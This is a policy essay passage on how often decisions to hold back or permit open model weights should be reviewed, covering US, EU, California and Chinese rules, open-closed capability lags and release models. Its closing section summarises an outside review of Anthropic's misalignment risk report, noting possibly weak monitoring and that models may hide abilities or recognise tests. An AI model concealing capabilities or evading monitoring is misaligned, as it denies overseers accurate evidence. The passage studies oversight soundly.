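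Leaving out open models could help smaller companies catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. But it also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026). Including open models might not have changed much for these Chinese companies, since the framework depends on voluntary cooperation. Joseph Hoefer, of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, said the framework was never going to be the right tool for them (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

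### An exemption that may not last

The exemption looked provisional from the start. On 5 August, Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open-weight models might face review later if there were a breakthrough in their capabilities. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cites a WIRED report from a week later that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. A model would then lose the exemption on reaching that level, though its developer could still decline the review.

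CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the framework it finalised in August. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know what the framework covered. His headline called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and Xinhua reported that some companies do see a risk in releasing a model without the review.

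Without a published text, a developer can't tell what "frontier-level" means, and the definition could determine whether a review is ever triggered. Suppose the best closed model scores 70 on a hacking test in January and 90 in July, while the best open model reaches 70 in July. If "frontier-level" means equal to the best closed model at the time, the open model is still 20 points short and stays exempt. Open models could remain exempt for years, however dangerous they became, as long as they stayed a few months behind. If "frontier-level" instead means a fixed score of 70, the open model qualifies for review in July.

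A fixed score follows the danger more closely, but it too can go out of date. Once several models scoring above 70 are public and software companies have adapted to them, reviewing every new one would use up testers' time for little benefit.

The trigger would also have to work before publication. A developer that considers itself exempt has no reason to send its model to the government, and if officials discover after publication that the model was frontier-level, it is too late. The June order partly solves this by letting developers ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered, but this only helps if they ask.

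### A threshold that moved with open models

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued export controls on model weights as part of what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The controls could adjust automatically, because a closed model became exempt once someone published a stronger open-weight model. This required no review, so officials had no review deadline to miss.

This trigger's outcome is decided in advance. It suits the idea of marginal risk, but it could only loosen the controls. If defenders fell behind, or researchers found a new way to misuse an exempt model, officials would have had to write a new rule. Somebody would also have had to judge which of two models was more powerful, and a developer that wanted to escape the controls would have had a stake in the answer.

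The rule was meant to keep closed models from leaking abroad. It exempted weights that were already public, so it couldn't have stopped a company from publishing its own. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

### Advice to keep watching

The NTIA's 2024 report, which President Biden requested in his October 2023 executive order on AI, recommended a looser approach. The government would first collect evidence about open models' risks and benefits by doing its own research and encouraging outside tests. Officials would then compare the evidence with thresholds for action. If a model or class of models crossed one, they could respond, for example by restricting access to weights.

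A trigger of this kind needs someone to set the thresholds and someone to keep checking them. The NTIA described what both jobs would involve but didn't set the thresholds itself. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release open models.

The government carried out part of the first step. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025, and American and British testers examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. But there is no public sign that the government has set thresholds for restricting open weights. The National Security Agency's classified threshold comes closest, but the August framework applies only to closed models. The government has announced no procedure for combining that closed-model threshold with its test results for open models.

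### What the EU can change, and when

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical files for regulators and for companies building on their models. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they publish a model's weights under a free and open licence, along with information about its design and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

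The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold stays the same until someone changes it, unlike one that follows the best open-weight model. The European Commission can raise or lower the Act's threshold as algorithms and chips improve, without a new law, but has no deadline for doing so.

The Commission's power to change the threshold has a sunset clause. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the member governments object at least three months before the end. If the power lapsed, the threshold would stay at its last value, so no model would be freed from regulation. Changing the threshold would then require new legislation.

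The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. After six months, a developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider. If the Commission keeps the classification, the developer can ask again six months later. For an open-weight developer, a successful request would restore the lighter paperwork.

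The procedure that lets a developer ask the Commission to reassess its model's classification is the nearest existing one to a scheduled review of a decision about a single model. It puts the burden on the developer, which usually knows most about the model, and the requirement for new reasons should discourage the developer from making the same request twice a year. But the Commission may decline to reassess the model, and the classification stands in the meantime. Nobody outside the developer can use the procedure to argue that a model has become more dangerous, though a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission separately.

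None of this requires a developer to get permission before publishing. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may happen while the weights are still private, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Commission's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, include ordering a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to restrict a model could keep its weights private if it came before publication. An order to withdraw a published model would mostly affect the official download page.

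The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. Reports on narrower subjects are due in 2028. These are ordinary review clauses, so the Act continues even if the evaluations are not completed. A yearly check covers the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but not the rules on open models.

The EU's code of practice sets much shorter intervals. Developers that sign it must generally update their safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to think their earlier conclusions no longer hold. But for an open model, a bad finding could hold back only versions not yet published. Signing is voluntary, and Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, declined in 2025.

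### California's first deadline

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether open or closed. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how the results affect their decisions to release models.

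The state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the law's definitions. The first recommendations are due within weeks, by 1 January 2027.

As with the EU evaluations, the old definitions stay in force if no one acts. The department can only recommend changes, so even if it reports on time in January 2027, a change would still need a bill, a vote and the governor's signature. California laws usually take effect at the start of the following year, so the change might not apply until January 2028. A model trained more efficiently, with fewer than 10^26 operations, could be public long before then.

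The companies must also review their frameworks at least once a year. They must publish any significant change, and their reasons for it, within 30 days of making it.

### A temporary ban on state rules

Some members of Congress have wanted to suspend state laws like California's. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Senators discussed shortening the suspension to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

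The ten-year suspension was a ban with a sunset clause, but it applied to states rather than developers. States could have enforced their laws again when it ended, unless Congress had extended it. Companies would probably have treated such a long suspension as permanent, as Gersen suggests lobbyists do with distant expiry dates.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a unified national approach, reflecting its view that the growing number of state AI laws holds back innovation, according to WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Replacing state laws with a national standard would be harder to undo than suspending them, since states would regain their powers only if Congress voted to return them.

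### China's open-ended interim rules

China's government has encouraged companies to publish their models. Its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy included support for open-source projects. Companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have continued to release weights in 2026.

The main Chinese rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and are officially titled "interim measures", but they have no expiry date. They apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in China, many of which must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. They do not cover a company that only develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, but a start-up that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot would have to comply.

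A Chinese standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and released a second version a year later that pays more attention to the risks of open models. The framework isn't binding and sets no date for a third version. The Chinese government could change its policy on open weights much faster than the EU could amend its AI Act, but nothing in these rules requires it to review that policy on a schedule.

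### What developers promise themselves

Company frameworks come closest to governing the decision to release weights, because in most places the developer makes that decision. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the company would test a model again after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months' worth of further improvements. The second condition kept the company from waiting indefinitely for the first. In 2026 Anthropic moved to publishing risk reports every three to six months. But it doesn't publish its models' weights, so these reviews mostly affect hosted access and security.

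OpenAI, which publishes some model weights, may relax its safeguards under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the chance of severe harm.

This resembles the self-adjusting export rule, except that people decide whether to make the adjustment. It would let OpenAI reconsider a hold that a rival had made pointless. But OpenAI itself would make that decision, just as it was losing customers to the rival, and the framework has no clause requiring stricter safeguards when competitors become more careful.

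In its 2025 framework, Meta promised not to release a model it rated as high risk until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. The promise applied to open weights but included no date for reviewing a model again after Meta had held it back.

### Which rules could reach a decision on weights?

| Rule | Device | If nobody acts | Could it affect whether weights are published? |
|---|---|---|---|
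| US order of June 2026 | None, though government access ends after 30 days | The order continues | Not directly, because it creates no licence |
| Exemption for open models in the August framework | Trigger, according to press reports | The exemption continues | Only through a voluntary review |
| AI Diffusion Rule, withdrawn | Self-adjusting trigger | Controls loosen as open models improve | No, it exempted published weights |
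| NTIA advice of 2024 | Trigger, with no thresholds set | Weights stay unrestricted | Yes, if the government had set thresholds |
| EU power to change the 10^25 threshold | Sunset clause that renews itself | The power continues | Indirectly, by changing which models face extra duties |
| EU classification of one model | Review at the developer's request | The classification stands | Indirectly, for the same reason |
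| Evaluation of the EU AI Act | Review clause | The Act continues | Only if it leads to a new law |
| EU code of practice | Review clause and trigger | The developer breaks its commitment | Yes, for versions not yet published |
| SB 53 definitions | Review clause | The definitions stay | Indirectly, through companies' frameworks |
| Suspension of state laws, rejected | Sunset clause | States can enforce their laws again | Yes, by blocking state limits on release |
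| China's interim measures | None | The measures continue | No, they cover public services |
| OpenAI's framework | Trigger | Its safeguards stay | Yes, for OpenAI's own models |

The California law could give company promises more force than they have elsewhere. A large developer that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer of the hypothetical model Heron had promised in its framework to re-examine a hold every six months, the state's attorney general could sue it for missing a review. The developer could avoid this by removing the promise first, provided it published the change and its reasons. A company that has never promised a review date doesn't have to explain why, so the law may also make developers more reluctant to set one.

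## How soon should a decision on weights be reviewed?

Review intervals in AI laws and company policies range from a few months to four years, but nobody chose them for a hold on weights. For a hold on the hypothetical model Heron, the right interval depends mainly on how soon somebody else will publish an equally capable model and how quickly defenders can use the time. Researchers have measured the first fairly well but have hardly measured how quickly defenders can act.

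### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag. They take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that did as well, and measure the time between the two models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test used for this estimate. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for someone with ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second test used simulated computer networks,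 one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far into this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few of them. Its range of four to seven months also describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model it tested. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking. Even so, the gap seems to be narrowing, since AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

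The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure in October with a newer model. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The lag is shorter on general tests. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) report that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had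 reached 64 days earlier.

| Estimate | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Epoch's index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Epoch's general index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's general index | 64 days on 4 November, 93 days on 3 December |

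Raschka's figure rose from 64 to 93 days because no better open-weight model appeared in those 29 days. A lag measured this way grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model, then drops. So a review of Heron on 3 November could have found a much wider gap than a review two days later.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks, but CAISI found it significantly worse on a software engineering test that CAISI had written. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies,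 whose setup errors can lower the models' scores.

All these lags are measured from the date a closed model went on sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Heron was better than anything on the market when the authority imposed the hold, the lag before an open-weight equivalent arrives would probably be longer than those in the table.

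Closed models have also improved a great deal since AISI's July estimate. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match such jumps, so the gap could widen.

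### How quickly does the evidence age?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is the model's time horizon.

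*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. The figure is less precise than it looks. In January, METR (2026) said that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

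If open and closed models both double their time horizons every 3.6 months, the open ones can stay six months behind indefinitely, so faster progress doesn't by itself shorten the lag. But the doubling time does affect how long a test result stays useful, because the tools around Heron change during a hold even though its weights don't. Someone with a much better AI assistant may find it easier to strip Heron's safeguards or build software that makes Heron more effective.

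Estimates of the pace can also go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026. An authority that had set its review interval using the first figure would have had good reason to shorten it three months later.

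### A race to install protection

A six-month lag helps defenders only if they use it. Commey models this as a developer's choice among four policies: offering only controlled access, usually on its own servers; giving selected defenders early access and publishing the weights after a fixed window; publishing immediately with safeguards; or publishing immediately with hardly any restrictions.

While a developer withholds a model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train their own model or wait for a rival to publish one. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant rate. In his baseline, the attackers' rate is 0.95 a year, or a little over 12 months on average to find a substitute, and the defenders' rate is 0.70, or about 17 months. After a year, an attacker would have a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute,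 and a defender would have a 50 percent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it at that point would add more to the defenders' abilities than to the attackers'.

That isn't enough to justify publishing the weights. Amateur criminals have little chance of finding a substitute themselves, so they would gain almost everything the model offers. If defenders find substitutes quickly and attackers don't, withholding the weights mostly delays attackers.

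For the policy of early access, Commey derives the chance that selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public:

P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

Here m is the defenders' deployment rate, s is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that either side wins before the window closes.

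Commey's baseline values are 2.5 for m and 0.95 for s, so on average defenders take just under five months and attackers take about 13 months to get a substitute. With these values, the formula gives a chance of about 9 percent for a 14-day window and about 60 percent for a six-month window. But the lags above suggest that attackers could get a substitute much sooner. If they need five months on average, s is 2.4, and the chance for a six-month window falls to 47 percent.

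| Window | Attackers need about 13 months (s = 0.95) | Attackers need 5 months (s = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 9% |
| 3 months | 42% | 36% |
| 6 months | 60% | 47% |
| 1 year | 70% | 51% |
| No limit | 72% | 51% |

With a 14-day window, the length Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, the attackers' speed hardly matters because few defenders can finish in time. In the faster race, extending the window from six months to a year raises the chance of success by only four percentage points. A longer window also doesn't make up for slow defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, so even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine.

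These inputs are illustrative, not estimated from data, and Commey warns that the lag between releases is not the same as the time an attacker needs. A thief could have the weights within a week, while another attacker might wait months for an open-weight model and then lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

The rate is also unlikely to be constant. With s at 2.4, the formula implies a 34 percent chance that attackers find a substitute within 64 days. But 64 days is the shortest of the five lags Raschka gives for individual releases, and the others range from 71 to 175 days. Unless attackers can steal or copy the model, the risk is probably low in the first two months and higher later.

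The defenders' rate is harder still to estimate, because it depends on both when a company writes a fix and when users install it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

Commey compares early access for defenders with an older problem in software security. In 2008 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu derived the best delay for society between discovering a software flaw and disclosing it publicly. The delay gives the software's maker time to fix the flaw, but somebody else may discover it in the meantime. Defenders would have to deal with the flaws Heron could find across many companies' products, so the 90 days usually allowed for a single flaw might be too short.

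### How far the model can guide a choice

At the baseline values, the best policy in Commey's model is early access for defenders followed by publication after 1.72 years. He says not to treat that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed. The policy also scores only slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent.

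These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Controlled access won in 7.7 percent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33.4 percent. Supporters of either policy could pick ranges that favoured it.

The results are more useful for deciding what a review should examine. Controlled access came out ahead in 2.5 percent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for amateur misuse and 38.2 percent in the highest. The attackers' speed in finding substitutes made less difference. Controlled access came out ahead in 25.3 percent of combinations when they were slowest and 12.9 percent when they were fastest. A reviewer who checked only whether open-weight models had caught up with Heron would miss amateur misuse, which affected the results more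 in this exercise.

Commey's model assumes that the developer fixes its policy and timing at the start, so it contains no reviews. But the same rates can be used to estimate what a review would find. If defenders and attackers both need about five months on average, then after six months there is a 47 percent chance that defenders will have protected themselves first, a 45 percent chance that attackers will have found a substitute first, and a 9 percent chance that neither will have happened. In the first two cases, a longer hold would do nothing more to give defenders a head start, although it might still keep Heron from amateur criminals.

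One side wins the race after about two and a half months on average. A first review at six months would often come long after that, while at three months the race would already be decided about 70 percent of the time. The authority might not know which side had won, because it can ask defenders whether they have installed protection but may never learn of a theft.

### Months or years?

Review cycles in other fields are much longer. American water permits last up to five years, Texas reviews most of its agencies every 12 years, and the EPA reviews each pesticide every 15. A sewage works discharges much the same waste in its fifth year as in its first, so a slow review may do little harm. If METR's trend continued for five years, the time horizon of leading models would double almost 17 times. That forecast is too distant to rely on, but it would be just as rash to assume that a decision about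 Heron could last as long as a water permit.

Even a year between reviews is probably too long for a hold based on hacking ability. Europe renews its conditional drug approvals every year, but a year is nearly twice the lag that Lee and Barry measured, so a hold could stay in place about six months after it stopped serving its purpose.

Very frequent reviews are expensive too. Suppose each review costs $2 million in testing and staff time, and the hold becomes pointless at a constant rate, after five months on average. Suppose each month the hold continues after that costs society $1.25 million in lost benefits, and the authority ends it at the first review after it becomes pointless.

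| Time between reviews | Expected number of reviews | Expected pointless months | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.5 | 0.5 | $11.7 million |
| 3 months | 2.2 | 1.6 | $6.5 million |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.6 | $7.3 million |
| 12 months | 1.1 | 8.2 | $12.4 million |

With these invented figures, reviewing every month costs nearly as much as reviewing every year. The cheapest interval is about three and a half months. Any interval from three to six months costs nearly the same, so an authority can choose a reasonable date without knowing the exact costs. If each review cost four times as much, the cheapest interval would be about six and a half months.

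The table leaves out the risk of clearing a dangerous model by mistake, which may be the best argument against reviewing too often. Suppose Heron remains dangerous for a year and each review has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing it. If the errors are independent, monthly reviews would have a 46 percent chance of releasing it by mistake, compared with 19 percent for quarterly reviews. The true difference is probably smaller, because the same testers would often repeat the same tests, so their errors would not be fully independent.

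Testers also need time between reviews. AISI published its results for GLM-5.2 within two months of the model's release, and Lee and Barry published theirs about seven weeks after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. METR says it sometimes has to skip models because its capacity is limited. Full assessments every month would probably overlap, as the EU's reviews of glyphosate did.

A hold based on hacking ability should probably get its first full review after three months and another every three to six months after that. Between reviews, staff could check each month whether anyone has published a comparable model, which costs far less than testing Heron again. Commey would also reopen a decision early after certain events, such as the release of new foreign weights.

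Permission to release a model's weights could reasonably lapse if it isn't used within three months of the tests that support it. If that limit is too strict, the only harm is another round of tests and a few weeks' delay.

The case for a review after three months is much weaker when the danger is biological. AISI says its results on hacking can't be extended to other capabilities, so the lags in hacking don't show how soon an open-weight model with equally dangerous biological capabilities would appear. Defences may also take longer to build, because companies that make DNA to order would have to change how they screen customers' requests. Delay has a quasi-option value only while somebody is learning something, so the authority should schedule the first review for when it expects new test results, even if that means waiting six months or a year.

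## Which failures should be expected if weight decisions are made temporary?

A well-timed review of an authority's hold on releasing the hypothetical model Heron can still fail. Officials might renew the hold without looking at new tests, or a rival might publish an equally capable model a week before the review. Some of these failures have occurred in legislatures and regulatory agencies for decades. Others arise only because nobody can take back weights once they are published.

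### Reviews that change nothing

The easiest mistake is to renew a decision without a real review, as American presidents do when they sign yearly extensions of old states of emergency. This is more tempting with weights because a release can't be undone. Wrongly renewing the hold on Heron delays its users by a few months, while wrongly ending it could do permanent damage. Careless renewal is more dangerous when the decision is an unused permission to release, because it lets the developer publish on the strength of old tests. Texas has tried the obvious remedy, a permanent staff that investigates each agency before the legislature votes. Legislators adopt most of the staff's recommendations but close few agencies.

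A decision can also outlast its expiry date. European pesticide approvals and American water permits stay in force while officials consider renewing them. For model weights, such a rule would only prolong a hold on release, but it would be dangerous if it extended an unused permission to release. In 2025 the EU's General Court told the European Commission to justify the length of each pesticide extension, but campaigners say the Commission kept proposing extensions. A limit that officials can't extend has worked better. President Trump's emergency tariff ended after 150 days, as the law required, although he replaced it under a different law.

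Sometimes the promised evidence never arrives. Drug companies have delivered many confirmatory studies late and some not at all. This failure is worse once weights are published, because withdrawing them would achieve little. During a hold, the evidence may be missing because nobody has a duty to study Heron. Drug companies that start their studies before approval seem to finish sooner, but a study of Heron would have to be complete before publication.

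### Deadlock and bargaining

Legislators can also miss a deadline because of an unrelated dispute, as Congress did when it let its law on sharing cyberattack information lapse. For Heron, a lapsed hold would be far worse than a lapsed permission, because the developer could publish the weights before anyone renewed the hold.

Texas gives an agency up to a year to wind down after its renewal bill fails, which gives legislators time to save it. If an authority let a hold on releasing weights expire by mistake, a short grace period would similarly keep the weights private while the authority corrected the error. Without a fixed end date, though, the grace period could become another way to extend the hold indefinitely.

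Anyone who can block a renewal can demand something for allowing it, as members of Congress have long done with temporary tax breaks. With weights, this bargaining happens before publication, because afterwards the developer needs nothing from the authority. An official might use the hold on Heron to extract promises about the developer's other models. Anthropic made broad promises of this kind in June 2026, before the government lifted its order against two of the company's models.

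Congress removed one such deadline in 2015 by making a research tax credit permanent, after extending it more than a dozen times since 1981. Companies no longer had to lobby to renew the credit, but they were soon lobbying against another scheduled change, which made them deduct research spending more slowly. Making Heron's hold permanent would defeat its purpose. The authority could instead say at the start what would end the hold, which would make later demands harder to justify.

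### A permission used on its first day

A developer that receives permission to publish has strong commercial reasons to do so immediately. If it does, an authority that reviews the decision six months later can examine what happened but can't undo the release.

Competition law is a closer comparison than drug regulation, since a merger is hard to undo once two companies have combined their staff and equipment. In 1957 El Paso Natural Gas acquired a rival pipeline company, and the US government took 17 years to reverse the deal. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. Officials now bring most of their challenges to large mergers before the companies combine.

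A waiting period would help with weights only if someone used it to test the model. The authority could give outside testers full access to Heron during those 30 days and cancel the permission if they found a serious problem. Publishing every test result for comment would be unwise, because details of what Heron can attack would also help criminals.

### The rush before a rule

Announcing a future restriction gives people a reason to act before it begins. Economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that landowners in North Carolina cut their trees earlier if endangered woodpeckers lived nearby, because the law would restrict logging if the birds moved in. Some owners therefore destroyed habitat that the law was meant to protect.

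A developer could do the same with weights. If an authority announced in March that publishing a model like Heron would require permission from September, the developer could skip some tests and publish in August. This would be harder to correct than most rushed decisions because the new rule couldn't affect copies already in circulation. None of the main AI laws requires permission to publish weights, so developers haven't faced such a deadline, and nobody knows how many would rush to beat one.

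Land-use planners try to prevent a rush to build ahead of new rules by freezing construction while they write them. Around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, a regional agency stopped most building on sensitive land for 32 months in the early 1980s. The freeze prevented a rush, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a temporary freeze doesn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. But a court order then kept many owners from building for about three more years. Freezing the publication of weights while officials write a rule would create the same risk of delay, because the freeze is itself a hold that officials could let drag on.

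### A foreign release overtakes the hold

A hold on Heron loses much of its purpose if a foreign company publishes an equally capable model. This failure is worse because the publication can't be reversed, so the authority can't wait for that model to disappear. The gap between open and closed models suggests that such a release could come within months, at least for hacking capabilities. In Commey's model, attackers can also look for several substitutes at once. If stealing the weights and waiting for a foreign release would each take a year on average, and the two are independent, an attacker pursuing both would need six months on average.

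A 1979 American law provided a way to end export controls that foreign competition had made pointless. The Commerce Department had to assess whether foreign suppliers offered comparable goods and generally drop the control if they did. In 1989 Commerce used this procedure to lift controls on ordinary desktop computers, over the Defense Department's objections. But in 1996 President Clinton exempted encryption from the procedure. Strict controls on encryption software lasted until 2000, although foreign companies were already selling strong products of their own.

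The encryption case suggests that officials will set aside such a trigger when they care most about the technology. They may sometimes be right to, because a foreign model that equals Heron on a benchmark might need more expensive chips or fail at the most dangerous tasks. The authority should therefore test the foreign model before ending the hold.

### Small increases that add up

A series of small increases, each allowed on its own, can also undo a hold. Suppose an authority refuses any release that raises the best public score on a hacking test by more than 10 points. The model Heron scores 90 and the best public model scores 50, so the authority imposes a hold. Other developers then publish models that score 58, 66, 74 and 82, and each passes because it adds only 8 points. At the next review, Heron is only 8 points above the best public model, so it passes too. The authority has now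 allowed a rise of 40 points that it would have refused in one step.

Ending Heron's hold may be right at that stage, since keeping one model private would do little about the model that scores 82. The mistake was to judge the four earlier releases separately. The mistake is worse because the releases are irreversible, so the authority can't return to the old baseline by withdrawing any of them.

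Tse and colleagues warn of this build-up, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, but part of the framework Tse and colleagues propose could make it worse. They recommend the heaviest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for open models well below that level. If closed models improve quickly, an open model could receive light checks this year despite being more capable than one that needed the heaviest testing last year. Their red lines don't depend on what other models can do, so they would limit this effect if developers applied them strictly.

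Measurement error also makes gradual increases harder to detect. If a test is accurate only to within 5 points, a developer can truthfully report that a model 4 points better than its predecessor shows no clear increase. Five such releases in a row would add 20 points. Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives, so an authority may lack good figures even for the increase from one release to the next.

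American air pollution law has limited this kind of build-up since 1977. In areas with clean air, it sets a baseline and caps the total pollution that new sources can add to it. States have usually let companies use up that amount in the order they apply, so an early factory can leave little room for later ones.

A fixed limit on the total capability of public models would give developers a similar reason to rush. A national authority also couldn't stop foreign developers from using up the limit. At every review, the authority could at least ask for both the risk the model adds and the total risk once it is public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives both figures, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

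### Who produces the evidence?

The developer usually produces most of the evidence for a review, because it has the model and the staff who trained it. It also has a stake in the outcome. Commey describes a private developer's interest as its profit minus the share of the harm it takes into account. Suppose publishing Heron would earn its developer $100 million and cause an expected $500 million in harm. If the developer counts only a tenth of that harm, it weighs a $50 million cost against the $100 million and wants to publish.

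Without lying, the developer's staff can get the answer they want by choosing, from several reasonable tests, the ones that make Heron look safe. A company that earns its money from hosted access may instead benefit from exaggerating the danger of publishing weights.

Outsiders need the weights to check these results properly. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, which look only at a model's answers, establish only a minimum for how dangerous the model could become. Testers learn more by modifying the model as an attacker would, but even then, some common tests make safeguards look more durable than they are.

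Recent reviews of Anthropic by METR, which measures time horizons, show how much outsiders can establish with different kinds of access. The reviews concern how Anthropic develops and uses its own models, not a decision on publishing weights. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

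Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

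The reviewers could therefore find weaknesses in the developer's argument, and learn what its conclusion depended on, just by reading its internal report. Knowing what a conclusion depends on helps in setting a review date, because a finding that rests on limited capability may not hold for the next model. But the reviewers couldn't check the report against Anthropic's raw data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than staff believe and may recognise tests more often. It also includes a review by Claude, but this provides little independent scrutiny because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

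Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it removed nothing and their conclusions didn't change. That is to its credit, but the public can't tell whether a company with a veto has blocked other reviews.

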